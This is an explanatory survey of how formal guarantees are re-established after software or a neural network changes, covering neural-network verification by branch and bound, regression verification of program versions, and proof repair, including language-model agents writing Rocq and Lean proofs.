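# Re-establishing guarantees after a learned component changes: incremental verification, proof repair and the runtime-assurance alternative

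## What a guarantee covers and why a change voids it

Formal verification uses mathematical proof to show that a computing system behaves as required in every case of a stated kind, whereas testing covers only the cases that somebody tried. Chip makers and large software companies use formal verification on critical parts of their products. Over the past decade, researchers have extended it to neural networks, which are programs whose behaviour comes from numerical weights set automatically during training.

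A proof of this kind covers one version of one system, but learned components rarely stay the same. Developers fine-tune them (train them further on new data), compress them to run on cheaper hardware, or replace them outright. After each change, someone must re-establish the guarantee or replace it with another kind of protection. In *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) listed this among the obstacles to verified AI and wrote that verification must either allow for the learner's future changes or proceed incrementally as those changes happen.

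### The four parts of a guarantee

A guarantee here means a claim with four parts: a particular artefact (this network with these weights, this program text), a specification of what it must or must not do, assumptions about the environment it runs in, and a check that links the other three. In the usual procedure, as Seshia and colleagues describe it, a verifier takes a model of the system, a model of the environment and a property, and returns yes or no. A "no" normally comes with a counterexample, and a "yes" sometimes comes with a certificate that others can inspect.

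Wing (2020), in *Trustworthy AI*, writes the claim as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that model M satisfies property P in environment E. For learned models, Wing replaces E with D, the assumptions about data, because nobody expects such a model to work on arbitrary data. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), which proposes AI systems with quantitative safety guarantees, describes the same parts as a world model, a safety specification and a verifier.

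A change to any part voids the guarantee. The changed system may still be safe, but nobody has shown that it is.

The environment can change while the system stays the same. If an autonomous car drives a million miles without a test driver stepping in, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles, provided conditions don't change. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* points out that human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them, and the estimate might then no longer hold.

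The specification changes when engineers require more of the component. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, consider a car that encounters images outside the set of inputs its engineers had verified. The engineers enlarge the set, and the old proof does not cover the added part. Even a very small change to the specification can matter. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, explain that earlier rounds of this annual contest accepted counterexamples that violated the stated constraints within a small numerical tolerance. Relaxing the constraints this way can turn a property that holds into one that fails, so two verifiers with contradictory answers could in principle both count as correct. For 2026 the organisers checked counterexample inputs against the exact specification.

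A guarantee also depends on the verifier being correct. For *SoundnessBench*, Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) trained 26 small networks with hidden inputs that violate the property under test, then ran well-known verifiers on them. Two leading tools, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, reported proofs of false properties on networks with average-pooling layers, which replace each small window of values by its mean. Both used a software library that assumed the window always moves by its own width, and that produced wrong bounds without warning when it didn't. The library's developers have since fixed it, but any earlier proof that relied on the assumption was invalid, however well the network behaved. Errors still occur. In the 2026 contest, Ladner and colleagues counted 94 incorrect results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT and one for α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 instances.

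Finally, the artefact itself can change, either through retraining or because an untouched network is moved to a different chip. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, observe that verifiers analyse an ideal network that computes with real numbers, while the deployed network rounds its results in ways that depend on precision and the order of operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes to 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision. They built networks containing behaviour that such details trigger, and every verifier they tested gave wrong results on them.

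From here on the subject is changes to the artefact, with the specification, the environment and the check assumed to stay as they were.

### The verification problem for a network

Given a network N, a set φ of inputs and a condition ψ on outputs, the problem is to prove that N(x) satisfies ψ for every x in φ, or to find an x in φ for which it does not. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, uses a network that helps aircraft avoid collisions by choosing one of five advisories from five measurements, such as the distance and angle to an intruding aircraft. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the benchmark's properties, which requires that the network never advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and approaching. Here φ is a range for each of the five measurements, and ψ excludes one advisory.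 For image classifiers the usual property is local robustness, where φ contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a small amount per pixel, and ψ requires the same label for all of them.

A verifier is sound if every property it reports as proved is true. It is complete if, given enough time, it always ends with a proof or a genuine counterexample. We can rely on a reported proof only if the verifier is sound. Complete verification takes a lot of computation because of how neural networks work.

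Each neuron in a network computes z, a weighted sum of the previous layer's values plus a constant, and applies an activation function to it, most often the rectified linear unit, ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A verifier can compute lower and upper bounds for z over the whole of φ. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) defines a neuron as active if its lower bound is above zero, so that its output always equals z, and inactive if its upper bound is at or below zero, so that its output is always zero. In both cases the neuron behaves linearly over φ. If the bounds straddle zero, the neuron is unstable, and the verifier has to approximate it or treat the two cases separately.

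### A proof on two neurons

Consider as an example a network with one input x and two hidden neurons, whose values are z₁ = x and z₂ = −x before ReLU and h₁ and h₂ after it. The output is y = h₁ + h₂. The set φ is −1 ≤ x ≤ 1 and the condition ψ is y ≤ 1.5. The network computes the absolute value of x, so y never exceeds 1 for x in φ and the property holds.

Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to bound a network, cannot prove that y stays within the limit of 1.5. Both z₁ and z₂ lie between −1 and 1, so both neurons are unstable. Both h₁ and h₂ lie between 0 and 1, so the computed range for y is 0 to 2, which exceeds the limit. The upper bound is not a counterexample either, because y = 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The method bounds each neuron separately and so loses the fact that both depend on the same x. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025) call such a result a false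 alarm in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*. Interval arithmetic is sound, since the true range lies inside the computed one, but it is incomplete, since it can fail to prove a property that holds.

Leading verifiers use tighter bounds that are linear functions of the input. On this network those would be enough, because h₁ is at most (x + 1)/2 and h₂ is at most (1 − x)/2, and these bounds add up to 1. On larger networks, linear bounds usually still leave a gap, so the verifier splits the problem.

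Splitting on the first neuron gives two cases. If x ≥ 0, then h₁ ≤ 1 and z₂ is never positive, so h₂ = 0 and y ≤ 1. If x < 0, then h₁ = 0 and h₂ ≤ 1, so again y ≤ 1. The two cases cover φ, so the proof is complete. Two neurons have four on-off patterns, but two cases sufficed because fixing the first neuron also made the second stable. Duong, Xu and colleagues (2024) built a verifier around this effect in *Harnessing Neuron Stability to Improve DNN Verification*. In their four-neuron example, tightening one neuron's range from [−0.16, 0.9] to [0, 0.9] makes it stable, which cuts the sixteen possible patterns to eight.

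The general procedure is branch and bound. The verifier keeps a list of unsolved cases and computes a bound for each. It removes every case that the bound proves, stops if it finds a genuine counterexample, and splits the remaining cases. Zhang and colleagues work through an example in which the property is refuted. The first bound misses the requirement by 2.1, but this is a false alarm, and two rounds of splitting produce four cases. The bound proves two of them and raises another false alarm on the third. The fourth contains an input that really does violate the property, so the search stops.

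Branch and bound on ReLU neurons is complete because the splitting has to end. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) explains that once every unstable neuron has a fixed sign, the network is an affine map (a linear function plus a constant) and the remaining problem is convex, which standard optimisation methods can settle. With U unstable neurons, there may be up to 2ᵁ cases to check. Each neuron that a tighter bound stabilises halves that maximum, so most of the effort goes into tightening bounds and choosing where to split. Ladner and colleagues report that the winning tools in the 2026 contest still combined bound propagation with branch and bound.

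### One weight changes

Now suppose fine-tuning moves the weight in the second neuron from −1 to −1.1, so that z₂ = −1.1x. Everything else stays the same. The old proof consisted of six steps:

| Case | Step in the old proof | For the new network |
|---|---|---|
| x ≥ 0 | h₁ ≤ 1 | holds |
| x ≥ 0 | z₂ ≤ 0, so h₂ = 0 | holds |
| x ≥ 0 | y ≤ 1 | holds |
| x < 0 | h₁ = 0 | holds |
| x < 0 | h₂ ≤ 1 | false: h₂ can reach 1.1 |
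| x < 0 | y ≤ 1 | false: y can reach 1.1 |

The old proof is invalid for the new network because two of its statements are now false. But four steps still hold, the two cases still cover every input, and replacing 1 with 1.1 in the last two rows repairs the proof, since 1.1 is still below 1.5. *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee et al., 2023) presents IVAN, an incremental verifier that uses the parts of a proof that survive such a change.

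The four surviving steps are not evidence of safety. If the weight had changed to −1.6, the same four steps would still hold, but the property would be false because the output at x = −1 would be 1.6. Anyone who reuses an old proof has to rerun the broken steps, and may find that they cannot be repaired.

### Local edits and changes to every weight

Programmers have long reused proofs between versions of a program, which is easier than reusing them between versions of a neural network. A program consists of functions with interfaces, and a proof about one function normally relies only on the others' specifications. If a programmer rewrites the body of a sorting routine and it still sorts, the proofs about its callers still hold. Edits to a definition that the whole program shares are an exception. Ugare and colleagues contrast program commits, which often touch a small part of a large program,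 with network updates, most of which change weights across one or many layers.

At each training step, the algorithm computes how a small change in each weight that is free to move would affect the error, then adjusts all of those weights together. The network has no internal interface at which the effect of an adjustment stops. In the proof format that Cheng and Yan use, the old proof stores a set for each layer that contains every value the layer can produce. The property carries over if each new layer still maps the stored set before it into the stored set after it. If only one layer had changed, one such check would be enough. After ordinary fine-tuning, every layer needs its own check, although the checks are small and can run in parallel.

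How many weights change depends on the training method. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published language models before and after further training, counting a weight as unchanged if it moved by no more than 0.00001. Reinforcement learning, which trains on rewards or preferences, left 68.5 to 96% of weights unchanged, compared with 6 to 15% for supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers.

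The second figure probably helps proof reuse less than it seems to. The changed weights were spread across nearly all the weight matrices, and only the normalisation layers were mostly unchanged. A bound on a late layer depends on every layer before it, so changing a few weights near the input can put all the later bounds out of date. The models also have billions of weights, far more than the networks that complete verifiers handle, so the study describes the updates but doesn't establish how much computation verifying them would take.

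Developers who change a component can respond in several ways. The simplest is to verify each new version from scratch, which takes the full effort every time. They can instead reuse the old proof, keeping the steps that still hold and redoing the rest, or prove that the two versions are similar enough for the old guarantee to carry over. They can also plan for updates by certifying a whole region of weight settings in advance and training only inside it. When a proof isn't feasible, testing on random samples can still bound how often the new version fails. Or they can leave the component unverified and guard it at run time, as in the Simplex architecture, where a trusted controller takes over when the unverified one is about to do something dangerous.

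## Regression verification: proving a new program version against the old one

The first obstacle to verifying a new version of an ordinary program is usually the lack of a specification. In *Regression Verification* (2005), Strichman and Godlin doubted that programmers would ever write specifications for large programs, because describing what a piece of code should do is often as hard as writing it. Regression testing avoids this problem by using the old version's output as the expected output. Testers run both versions on the same inputs and investigate any differences. Strichman and Godlin proposed doing the same with proofs, by taking the previous version as the specification and proving that the new one returns the same result for every input.

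Program changes go wrong often enough to make regression verification worthwhile. *Partial Contracts Suffice* (Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that between 14.8% and 24.4% of post-release fixes across major operating systems were incorrect.

No algorithm can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, but closely related versions are a favourable case. Godlin and Strichman's 2013 article *Regression verification* gives three reasons. First, the engineer needs no separate specification. Second, the problem splits into smaller ones, since most functions in the new version have a counterpart in the old. Third, the prover doesn't have to search for an invariant, a statement that stays true through every round of a loop or recursion. Finding one is usually the hardest part of a proof, but for two similar versions, "equal inputs give equal outputs" is usually enough.

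### The proof rule on two versions of one function

Godlin and Strichman (2008), in *Inference rules for proving the equivalence of recursive procedures*, illustrate their rule on two ways of computing a greatest common divisor:

```
gcd1(a, b):                     gcd2(x, y):
    if b = 0: return a              z = x
    return gcd1(b, a mod b)         if y > 0: z = gcd2(y, z mod y)
                                    return z
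```

The number of recursive calls depends on the input, so a prover can't simply expand them. The rule instead replaces the recursive call in gcd1 and the one in gcd2 with calls to the same uninterpreted function, H. The prover assumes only that H gives equal results for equal arguments.

What remains is two short bodies without recursion. Give both the same non-negative inputs, so that a = x and b = y. If b is 0, the first body returns a and the second returns x, which are equal. If b is positive, the first returns H(b, a mod b) and the second H(y, x mod y). The arguments match, so the results do too. The bodies therefore agree, and the rule concludes that gcd1 and gcd2 agree. (The inputs have to be non-negative because for b = −1 the first version would make a recursive call and the second would not.)

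The proof assumes that the inner calls agree in order to show that the outer ones do. This is not circular, because the proof is an induction on the depth of the recursion. Calls at the bottom make no further calls, so comparing the bodies covers them without any assumption. Calls one level up rely only on those below, and so on up to the top. The argument works for any finite depth, although the prover checks only one copy of each body.

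Godlin and Strichman built the rule into a tool for C programs, the Regression Verification Tool (RVT). RVT first turns every loop into a recursive function, as Sayedoff and Strichman (2022) explain in *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)*. It then starts with the functions that call no others and works up to their callers. Once it has proved a pair equivalent, it replaces every call to either function with the same uninterpreted function, so later checks don't have to analyse their bodies. Each check is a small program with no loops or recursion, which an existing verifier can decide. However, Godlin and Strichman warn that a single multiplication of two integers can make even a short function hard to reason about.

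### What partial equivalence leaves open

The rule proves partial equivalence, meaning that if both versions receive the same input and both terminate, they return the same output. It does not cover inputs on which either version runs forever, so a new version that never terminates is partially equivalent to every old version.

Over a series of updates, this gap can hide a change in output. Suppose version 1 returns 10 on some input, version 2 hangs on it, and version 3 returns 20, while all three agree everywhere else. Versions 1 and 2 are partially equivalent, and so are versions 2 and 3, but versions 1 and 3 are not. A guarantee about outputs carries over safely only if someone has also shown that the old version terminates on every input in the specified set.

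Godlin and Strichman therefore add a second rule, for mutual termination: one version terminates exactly when the other does. Besides partial equivalence, the prover has to show that both bodies make their recursive calls under the same conditions and with the same arguments. The two gcd functions meet this requirement because "b is not 0" and "y is greater than 0" are the same condition for non-negative numbers. Partial equivalence and mutual termination together give full equivalence. Fully equivalent versions may still both run forever on the same input, and the new one may be much slower.

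Control software usually runs indefinitely, without a final result to compare, so a third rule compares the whole sequence of outputs that the two versions produce from the same sequence of inputs. Weigl, Ulbrich and Lentzsch have since shown how to divide proofs about such systems into smaller proofs about their components.

### Recursions that do not line up

The rule fails on many equivalent pairs, so a failed proof is no evidence that the versions differ. Suppose the old function adds up the numbers from 1 to n by calling itself on n − 1, and the new one takes two steps at a time and calls itself on n − 2. The prover then has H(n − 1) on one side and H(n − 2) on the other, with no fact relating them. A redundant check can also make the proof fail. If the new version adds n to the recursive call's result only when that result isn't negative, the condition always holds in practice, but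 the proof must allow for H returning a negative number.

Sayedoff and Strichman handle some of these cases by expanding calls until the two versions' calls match. In one of their examples, both versions compute Fibonacci numbers, but the first calls itself on n − 1 and n − 2, while the second calls itself twice on n − 2 and once on n − 3. Expanding the first version's call on n − 1 once replaces it with calls on n − 2 and n − 3, so the calls match and the rule applies. Their tool searches for the right expansion automatically. Some pairs have no such expansion, for example when one version sums an array from the front and the other from the back.

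*Automating Regression Verification* (Felsing, Grebing and colleagues, 2014) instead uses a solver to search for a relation between the two versions, called a coupling predicate. The example again sums the numbers from 1 to n. The old version g₁(n) returns g₁(n − 1) + n. The new version g₂(n, s) carries a running total s, calls itself on (n − 1, n + s), and returns s once n reaches 0. The two versions take different arguments, but at every step g₁(n) + s = g₂(n, s). The solver found this relation in about three seconds, without needing to derive the formula n(n + 1)/2 for the sum. Setting s to 0 gives g₁(n) = g₂(n, 0), the equivalence the programmer wanted.

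Felsing and colleagues' tool proved equivalence for 20 of 23 pairs of equivalent programs, while RVT did so for 8. For one of the 20, they first had to unroll a loop by hand. Their tool also found a genuine counterexample for each of nine pairs that differed. The programs were tiny, with 16 to 53 lines per pair. Felsing and colleagues expect the effort to depend mainly on how much two versions differ rather than on their size, but their measurements only partly support this. When they added identical code around both versions in one pair, growing the pair from 22 lines to 42, the proof time rose from 3.9 seconds to 8.0.

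### Verifying only the difference

Real updates usually change behaviour somewhere, so several tools look for differences or restrict the comparison. Lahiri, Hawblitzel and colleagues built SymDiff at Microsoft Research (*SymDiff*, 2012). It checks whether two versions are equivalent and displays any differences in behaviour it finds. It works on Boogie, an intermediate language for verification into which translators convert C, C# and machine code. *Mutual Summaries*, by Hawblitzel, Kawaguchi and colleagues, added contracts that relate the inputs and outputs of two functions, whether by equality or by some other relation.

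Conditional equivalence requires the two versions to agree on only some inputs. Godlin and Strichman give the example of a programmer who adds a feature behind a new flag. The versions should differ when the flag is on, so the useful theorem is that they agree whenever it is off.

*Differential assertion checking* (2013) compares the two versions only on their assertions, instead of requiring equal outputs. Assertions are conditions the programmer expects to hold at particular lines, and the method looks for inputs on which the old version passes and the new one fails. It combines both versions into a single program that an ordinary verifier can check. Suppose both versions write to position i of a buffer whose length the caller decides. A verifier given only the new version has to warn of a possible overflow. If a verifier given the combined program can show that the new i is never negative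 and never larger than the old i, then the new version is safe wherever the old one was, whatever the caller does.

Change-impact analysis reduces the amount of code to compare. Strichman and Godlin noticed that once a function changes, neither it nor any function that calls it, directly or indirectly, can be treated as identical without a proof. An impact analysis follows the flow of data and control from the edited statements and marks what they can affect. Charalambous and colleagues describe an earlier method that keeps only the marked behaviour in the equivalence proof, but they point out that the analysis requires access to all the code it covers.

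### Reusing what the verifier learned

An engineer who has a specification can verify the new version against it directly, reusing intermediate results from the previous verification run to save time. This proof doesn't require the new version to match the old one, so it doesn't treat faults in the old version as correct behavior.

The results worth keeping depend on how the verifier works. Many verifiers for C check a simplified version of the program that tracks only a few facts, such as whether a variable is positive. If the simplified program can't reach an error, neither can the real one. If it can, the verifier checks whether the path to the error is real. When it isn't, the verifier adds facts that rule the path out and starts again. The set of tracked facts is called the precision, and finding a good one can take many rounds. Beyer and colleagues introduced precision reuse, which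 starts verifying the new version with the precision that worked for the old one. A badly chosen precision wastes time but can't make an unsafe program pass, because the simplified program includes every behaviour of the real one whichever facts the verifier tracks.

In *When Regression Verification Meets CEGAR*, He, Yu and Cai (2018) also store summaries of procedures. In their example, a procedure returns a + 1 if its second argument is nonzero and a − 1 otherwise. The verifier records that the result is greater than a when the second argument is nonzero, and not greater than a when it is zero. When a programmer rewrites the main program but leaves this procedure alone, the verifier can use the two summaries to prove the new main program safe without analysing the procedure again. A summary applies only if the verifier is tracking the same facts as before and the new call meets the summary's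 input condition.

Reusing summaries saved 31.4% of the verification time on 534 revisions of 89 Linux device drivers. This is useful, but most of the verification time remains.

Meta's analyser, Infer, uses stored summaries to check code changes as engineers submit them. It re-examines the procedures that changed and those that depend on them, and posts warnings during code review. It looks for certain kinds of fault, such as null-pointer errors and memory leaks, which is much less than proving that the program meets its specification. This narrower goal is partly why the analysis can keep up with the engineers.

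### Contracts that a language model guesses

A contract is a specification that a proof about one function uses in place of another function's code. It states what the other function requires, what it ensures and which memory it may change. Programmers rarely write contracts, so Charalambous and colleagues use a language model to guess them, and argue that the guesses can be quite incomplete.

Their example is a function that shrinks a box. The old version subtracts 2 from the width but forgets the height, and the new version subtracts 2 from both. One caller uses only the width. A full equivalence check would reject the fix, because the height really does change. The model proposes a contract which requires that the new width be the old width minus 2 and leaves the height free. The verifier then runs two checks:

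1. Every result that the old function can produce satisfies the contract.
2. Every result that the contract allows agrees with the new function's result on the part that the caller uses.

Together these checks show that the caller can't notice the change. The first shows that the contract allows every result of the old function, and the second shows that any result the contract allows agrees with the new function's result on the width. A partial contract is enough because it only has to be precise about the width.

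This reasoning never relies on the model being right. If the model guesses something false about the old function, the first check fails, and the verifier returns a counterexample that the model uses to try again. If the guess is true but too vague, the second check may report a difference that doesn't exist, but it won't produce a false proof. The remaining danger is a contract whose requirements no input can meet, since every function satisfies it trivially. The tool tests for such contracts and reports the result as inconclusive. Soundness still depends on the verifier, and the guarantee covers only inputs on which both versions terminate.

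Models are good at writing these contracts for small programs. On 51 C programs averaging about 20 lines, the verifier accepted contracts for 36 with Claude Opus 4.8, 40 with Kimi K2.6 and 36 with Qwen3.6-27B, most of them at the first attempt. Charalambous and colleagues then asked the models to strengthen the contracts. Of the 20 Opus contracts that their tool could compare before and after, 18 stayed equally strong, so skipping this step seems to lose little.

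The results on actual pairs of versions are weaker. The benchmark has 272 pairs of C programs, 147 labelled equivalent and 125 labelled different. Without contracts, the tool reached a verdict on 70 pairs and ran out of time or failed on the rest. It never reported that two programs were equivalent when they differed, and it found nine pairs that the benchmark had wrongly labelled equivalent. With contracts from Opus, it reached 105 verdicts. None of the 35 new verdicts was a proof of equivalence; 9 were real differences and 26 were false alarms. The other 167 pairs stayed undecided.

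That result is of little help to a developer who wants an update approved. The theorem shows that a partial contract can be enough, but on this benchmark the contracts mostly produced warnings, about three in four of them false. Better models could reduce the false alarms by writing tighter contracts, and switching to one would require no extra trust because the verifier checks every guess.

### Old faults and intended changes

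If the old version used as the specification is wrong, a proof of equivalence shows that the new version is wrong in the same way. Sayedoff and Strichman concede this, but defend equivalence as a weaker notion of correctness that engineers can apply to large programs that have no specification. Strict equivalence also rules out intended changes in behavior, so a bug fix fails the check just as a new bug does.

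The 2005 proposal left the user to decide whether each difference between the versions was a fault or a legitimate change. Strichman and Godlin saw that this wouldn't scale, because a single edit can produce exponentially many differing examples, so they planned to let users describe the permitted changes symbolically. Felsing and colleagues' tool can check that two versions differ in exactly the way such a description states, a property they call relational equivalence.

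For the box, a developer could specify that the width stays the same and that the new height is the old height minus 2. Only the intended fix satisfies this specification. The partial contract covers only the width, because that caller never reads the height, so it would still hold if the developer had typed 20 instead of 2.

A relative specification like this answers the complaint about intended changes if the developer states the change correctly, but it doesn't show that the old behaviour was right. Strichman and Godlin compared regression testing to induction, in which a developer checks an early, simple version and then checks each new version against the last. Without that first check, comparing versions protects only against new faults.

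A change that meets its relative specification can still break an old guarantee. Suppose somebody had proved that the old function never returns a negative height when the input box's height is not negative. The fix turns a height of 1 into −1, so the old theorem is false for the new version, even though that version meets its relative specification exactly. To keep a guarantee, the engineer has to show that it follows for the new version from the old guarantee and the permitted difference together. Strichman and Godlin listed a general form of this as an open problem, asking which variables one must follow from version to version to be sure that a property still holds.

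All of these comparisons also need two versions that resemble each other. Felsing and colleagues don't expect their method to find a proof when a programmer replaces bubble sort with quicksort, although both sort correctly. The same difficulty arises when an AI system rewrites a component from scratch, and a direct specification, such as "the output is sorted and contains the same items", is then a better starting point. A fine-tuned neural network keeps its structure but has no separate functions to pair, so comparing it with the original requires methods that track the difference between the two networks layer by layer.

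## Proof repair: making a broken machine-checked proof go through again

If a new version differs too much from the old one to be compared with it, it needs its own proof against a direct specification. For compilers, operating systems and other complicated programs, engineers often write such proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof. Widely used proof assistants include Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and Lean. A person or an AI system has to supply the proof, and it may stop working when the verified program changes. Proof repair means fixing the proof so that the proof assistant accepts it again.

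### What a proof assistant checks

To prove a theorem in Rocq, an engineer states it and then enters commands called tactics, such as "use induction on n". After each tactic, Rocq displays what is left to prove. The sequence of tactics is called the proof script. Rocq turns the script into a complete low-level proof, called a proof term, and a small program called the kernel checks that this term proves the stated theorem. As Bayazıt, Li and Si (2025) explain in *A Case Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs in Verification*, users therefore have to trust only a small part of Rocq. A script can come from any source, because the kernel rejects any proof term that doesn't prove the theorem.

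Scripts break easily. Rocq's library defines a list as either empty or an element placed in front of another list. Suppose we want to prove that appending the empty list to a list l leaves l unchanged. This script does it:

```
induction l as [ | a rest IH].
- reflexivity.                       (* l is empty *)
- simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.    (* l is a, then rest *)
```

The first line splits the proof into two cases, in the order the definition of lists gives them, and names the parts of the second case. If l is empty, both sides compute to the same value. If l is an element a followed by a shorter list, the script simplifies the goal and then uses IH, the assumption that the theorem holds for the shorter list.

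Now a programmer swaps the two lines of the definition, so that the non-empty list comes first. Lists work exactly as before and the theorem is still true, but Rocq rejects the script because the names and steps now belong to the wrong cases. The repair moves them:

```
induction l as [a rest IH | ].
- simpl. rewrite IH. reflexivity.
- reflexivity.
```

*Proof Repair across Type Equivalences* (Ringer, Porter and colleagues, 2020) makes the same swap with a longer lemma about reversing two joined lists. The six lines of its proof script can be arranged in 720 orders, and even the right order fails unless the names inside the induction commands are moved too.

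Rewriting a program often breaks proofs about it, even when the program's behavior stays the same. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) produced 458 rewritten versions of small Lean programs, each proved equivalent to its original in Lean, and rechecked the old proofs without editing them. When the rewrite moved some or all of the code into a helper function, an average of 4.3% of the human-written proofs still worked. For three AI provers, the figure was between 13.3% and 26.8% on the tasks they had solved.

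But most of the broken proofs were easy to fix. Mandiga and Li tried adding the new helper's name to a command already in the proof. This repaired 109 of the 139 proofs to which it applied, usually by changing two words or symbols on one line. The number of broken proofs is therefore a poor guide to how much work an update will cause, at least for programs this short.

### What upkeep costs

The largest verified systems have a lot of proof to maintain. Ringer and colleagues cite seL4, a verified kernel (the core of an operating system) whose proofs run to more than a million lines and took over 20 person-years. That total doesn't separate the effort of maintaining the proofs from the effort of writing them. Bayazıt and colleagues cite 8.9 lines of proof per line of code for a verified library of Haskell data structures.

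Proofs can also break when the proof assistant changes, even if the program stays the same. hs-to-coq, one of the projects that Bayazıt and colleagues studied, still depends on a version of Rocq from April 2019, and most of its code no longer works under later versions.

Ringer and colleagues quote a 1977 critique of program verification, according to which there is no reason to believe that verifying a modified program would be any easier than verifying the original. Their tools are meant to make it easier, at least for some kinds of change.

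### Extracting a patch from one example

Ringer's first repair tool, *PUMPKIN PATCH*, dates from 2018 and learns from a repair that an engineer has already made. Suppose a lemma used to conclude that n ≤ p + 1, and somebody strengthens it to n ≤ p. Other proofs that relied on the lemma still need n ≤ p + 1, so they break. The repair then goes as follows:

1. The engineer fixes one of the broken proofs by hand.
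2. The tool compares the old and new versions of that proof and searches for a general way to get from one to the other. Here it would be a function that turns any proof of n ≤ p into a proof of n ≤ p + 1. This function is the patch.
3. In each of the other broken proofs, the engineer applies the patch and then the new lemma.

The engineer can also add the patch to a list of hints that Rocq tries automatically, so the remaining proofs need no extra step. According to *QED at Large* (2020), a survey of proof engineering, the tool handled only simple changes. It had preliminary support for applying patches automatically and very limited support for proofs that use pattern matching or recursive definitions directly.

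### Carrying proofs over to an equivalent data type

Ringer and colleagues' next tool, Pumpkin Pi, repairs proofs after a change to a data type. It requires the old and new types to be equivalent, meaning that there is a function from each type to the other and applying one after the other always returns the original value. For the swapped list definition, one function converts an old list to a new one and the other converts it back. Pumpkin Pi found both functions and proved the equivalence automatically.

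The repair has three stages. First, a configuration describes both types in a common form, including how to build their values and how to do induction over them. For the new list, it presents the empty case first, as the old definition did. Next, the tool replaces every use of the old type in the proof term with its counterpart for the new type. Finally, it converts the new term into a suggested script that engineers can read and maintain. Working on terms avoids the problem of the 720 orderings, because a term records which argument belongs to which case.

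Pumpkin Pi removes all references to the old definition, so the project can delete it. A single command can repair Rocq's entire list module. An easier method would keep the old proof unchanged and convert data from new lists to old ones and back wherever the proof is used, but the project would then have to keep the old definition.

Ringer and colleagues also use equivalence for changes other than reordering, carrying proofs from unary to binary numbers and from lists to vectors, which are lists whose type states their length. A list alone lacks that length information, but a list paired with a proof that its length is n is equivalent to a vector of length n. The engineer has to prove the facts about length, and the tool does the rest of the repair. The tool can find the configuration automatically for four classes of change; for others, the engineer writes it.

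The method cannot help when the change alters what is true. If a program now returns different results, or an assumption behind the proof has become false, there may be no equivalence along which to carry the old theorem. Someone then has to find a new proof, and sometimes a new theorem.

### Language models that write the proof

A language model can attempt repairs that no fixed transformation covers, and the kernel rejects any invalid proofs it produces. In 2023, First, Rabe and colleagues presented Baldur, which used fine-tuned language models to write whole Isabelle proofs and to repair failed ones using Isabelle's error messages. Bayazıt and colleagues report that Baldur outperformed earlier systems, in which smaller models guided a search.

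Bayazıt and colleagues tested five newer models on 187 theorems from hs-to-coq, which translates Haskell programs into Rocq, and 579 from Verdi, a Rocq framework for distributed systems. Each model had one attempt per theorem and received no error messages. The best model on hs-to-coq proved 51.9% of the theorems, and the best on Verdi proved 30.6%. The same models proved only 27.8% and 6.6% without the preceding part of the file and the definitions that the original proof used. Some of the models' longer Verdi proofs were identical to the published ones, so the models may have memorised them.

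Results have since improved greatly. In *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification*, Kan, Kan and Ertel (2026) deleted the proofs from the four core modules of Iris, a Rocq library for reasoning about concurrent programs that share memory. Their system, Aria, gave each lemma to a general coding agent running Claude Opus 4.7. Whenever Rocq rejected a proof, Aria returned the failing line, the error message and the remaining goal, and the agent tried again.

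Aria proved all 4,257 lemmas, 79.2% of them on the first attempt. The run took about 380 hours of model time, or a little over five minutes per lemma. Aria also proved all 217 lemmas that Kan and colleagues took from a verification of Rust's standard libraries, and all 318 in a library about regular languages, where earlier language-model provers had proved about one in eight.

The original Iris proofs are public, so the agent could have drawn on memory here too. Kan and colleagues blocked its access to the internet and to the project's history, and report that its proofs differed from the originals except for trivial one-liners. They also gave it 72 lemmas that had no existing Lean proofs, taken from an unfinished Lean version of Iris, and it proved them all.

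Aria wrote new proofs of fixed statements about unchanged definitions, which is not quite repair. But if a theorem is still true after an update, an engineer can delete the broken proof and have an agent write another. At five minutes per lemma, finding proofs may no longer be the main obstacle for many verified programs. This would matter for systems that rewrite their own code.

A given model and set-up can still fail on some proofs. In *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), a model tried to restore two deleted proofs from a flight-control project and failed all four attempts at one of them. After the researchers supplied an exact identity that bounds a thruster's behaviour, the model restored both proofs at the first attempt, in about a minute and a half each. Two of the failed attempts had already stated the same identity, so its absence doesn't fully explain the failures.

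### When the old invariant becomes false

*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes an update that made part of the old argument false. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that frees memory another program no longer uses. It groups objects into generations by age. When it collects a young generation, it keeps the objects still in use without searching through all the older objects. The original proof relied on the invariant that no older object points to a younger one, which held as long as programs couldn't modify an object after creating it.

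The new version had to support programs that do modify objects. Such a program can create an object x, then create y and store a pointer to y inside x. If the collector doesn't look inside x, it may miss y and free memory that the program still needs. The new version therefore records every such pointer in a remembered set and treats the recorded pointers as additional places to start its search.

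Keeping the old invariant as an assumption would have made the proof easier, but the theorem would then have covered only programs that never use the new feature. The replacement invariant is that every pointer from an older object to a younger one is in the remembered set. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, proposed this invariant and wrote the first formal definition. Wang then judged whether it was the right condition for this collector.

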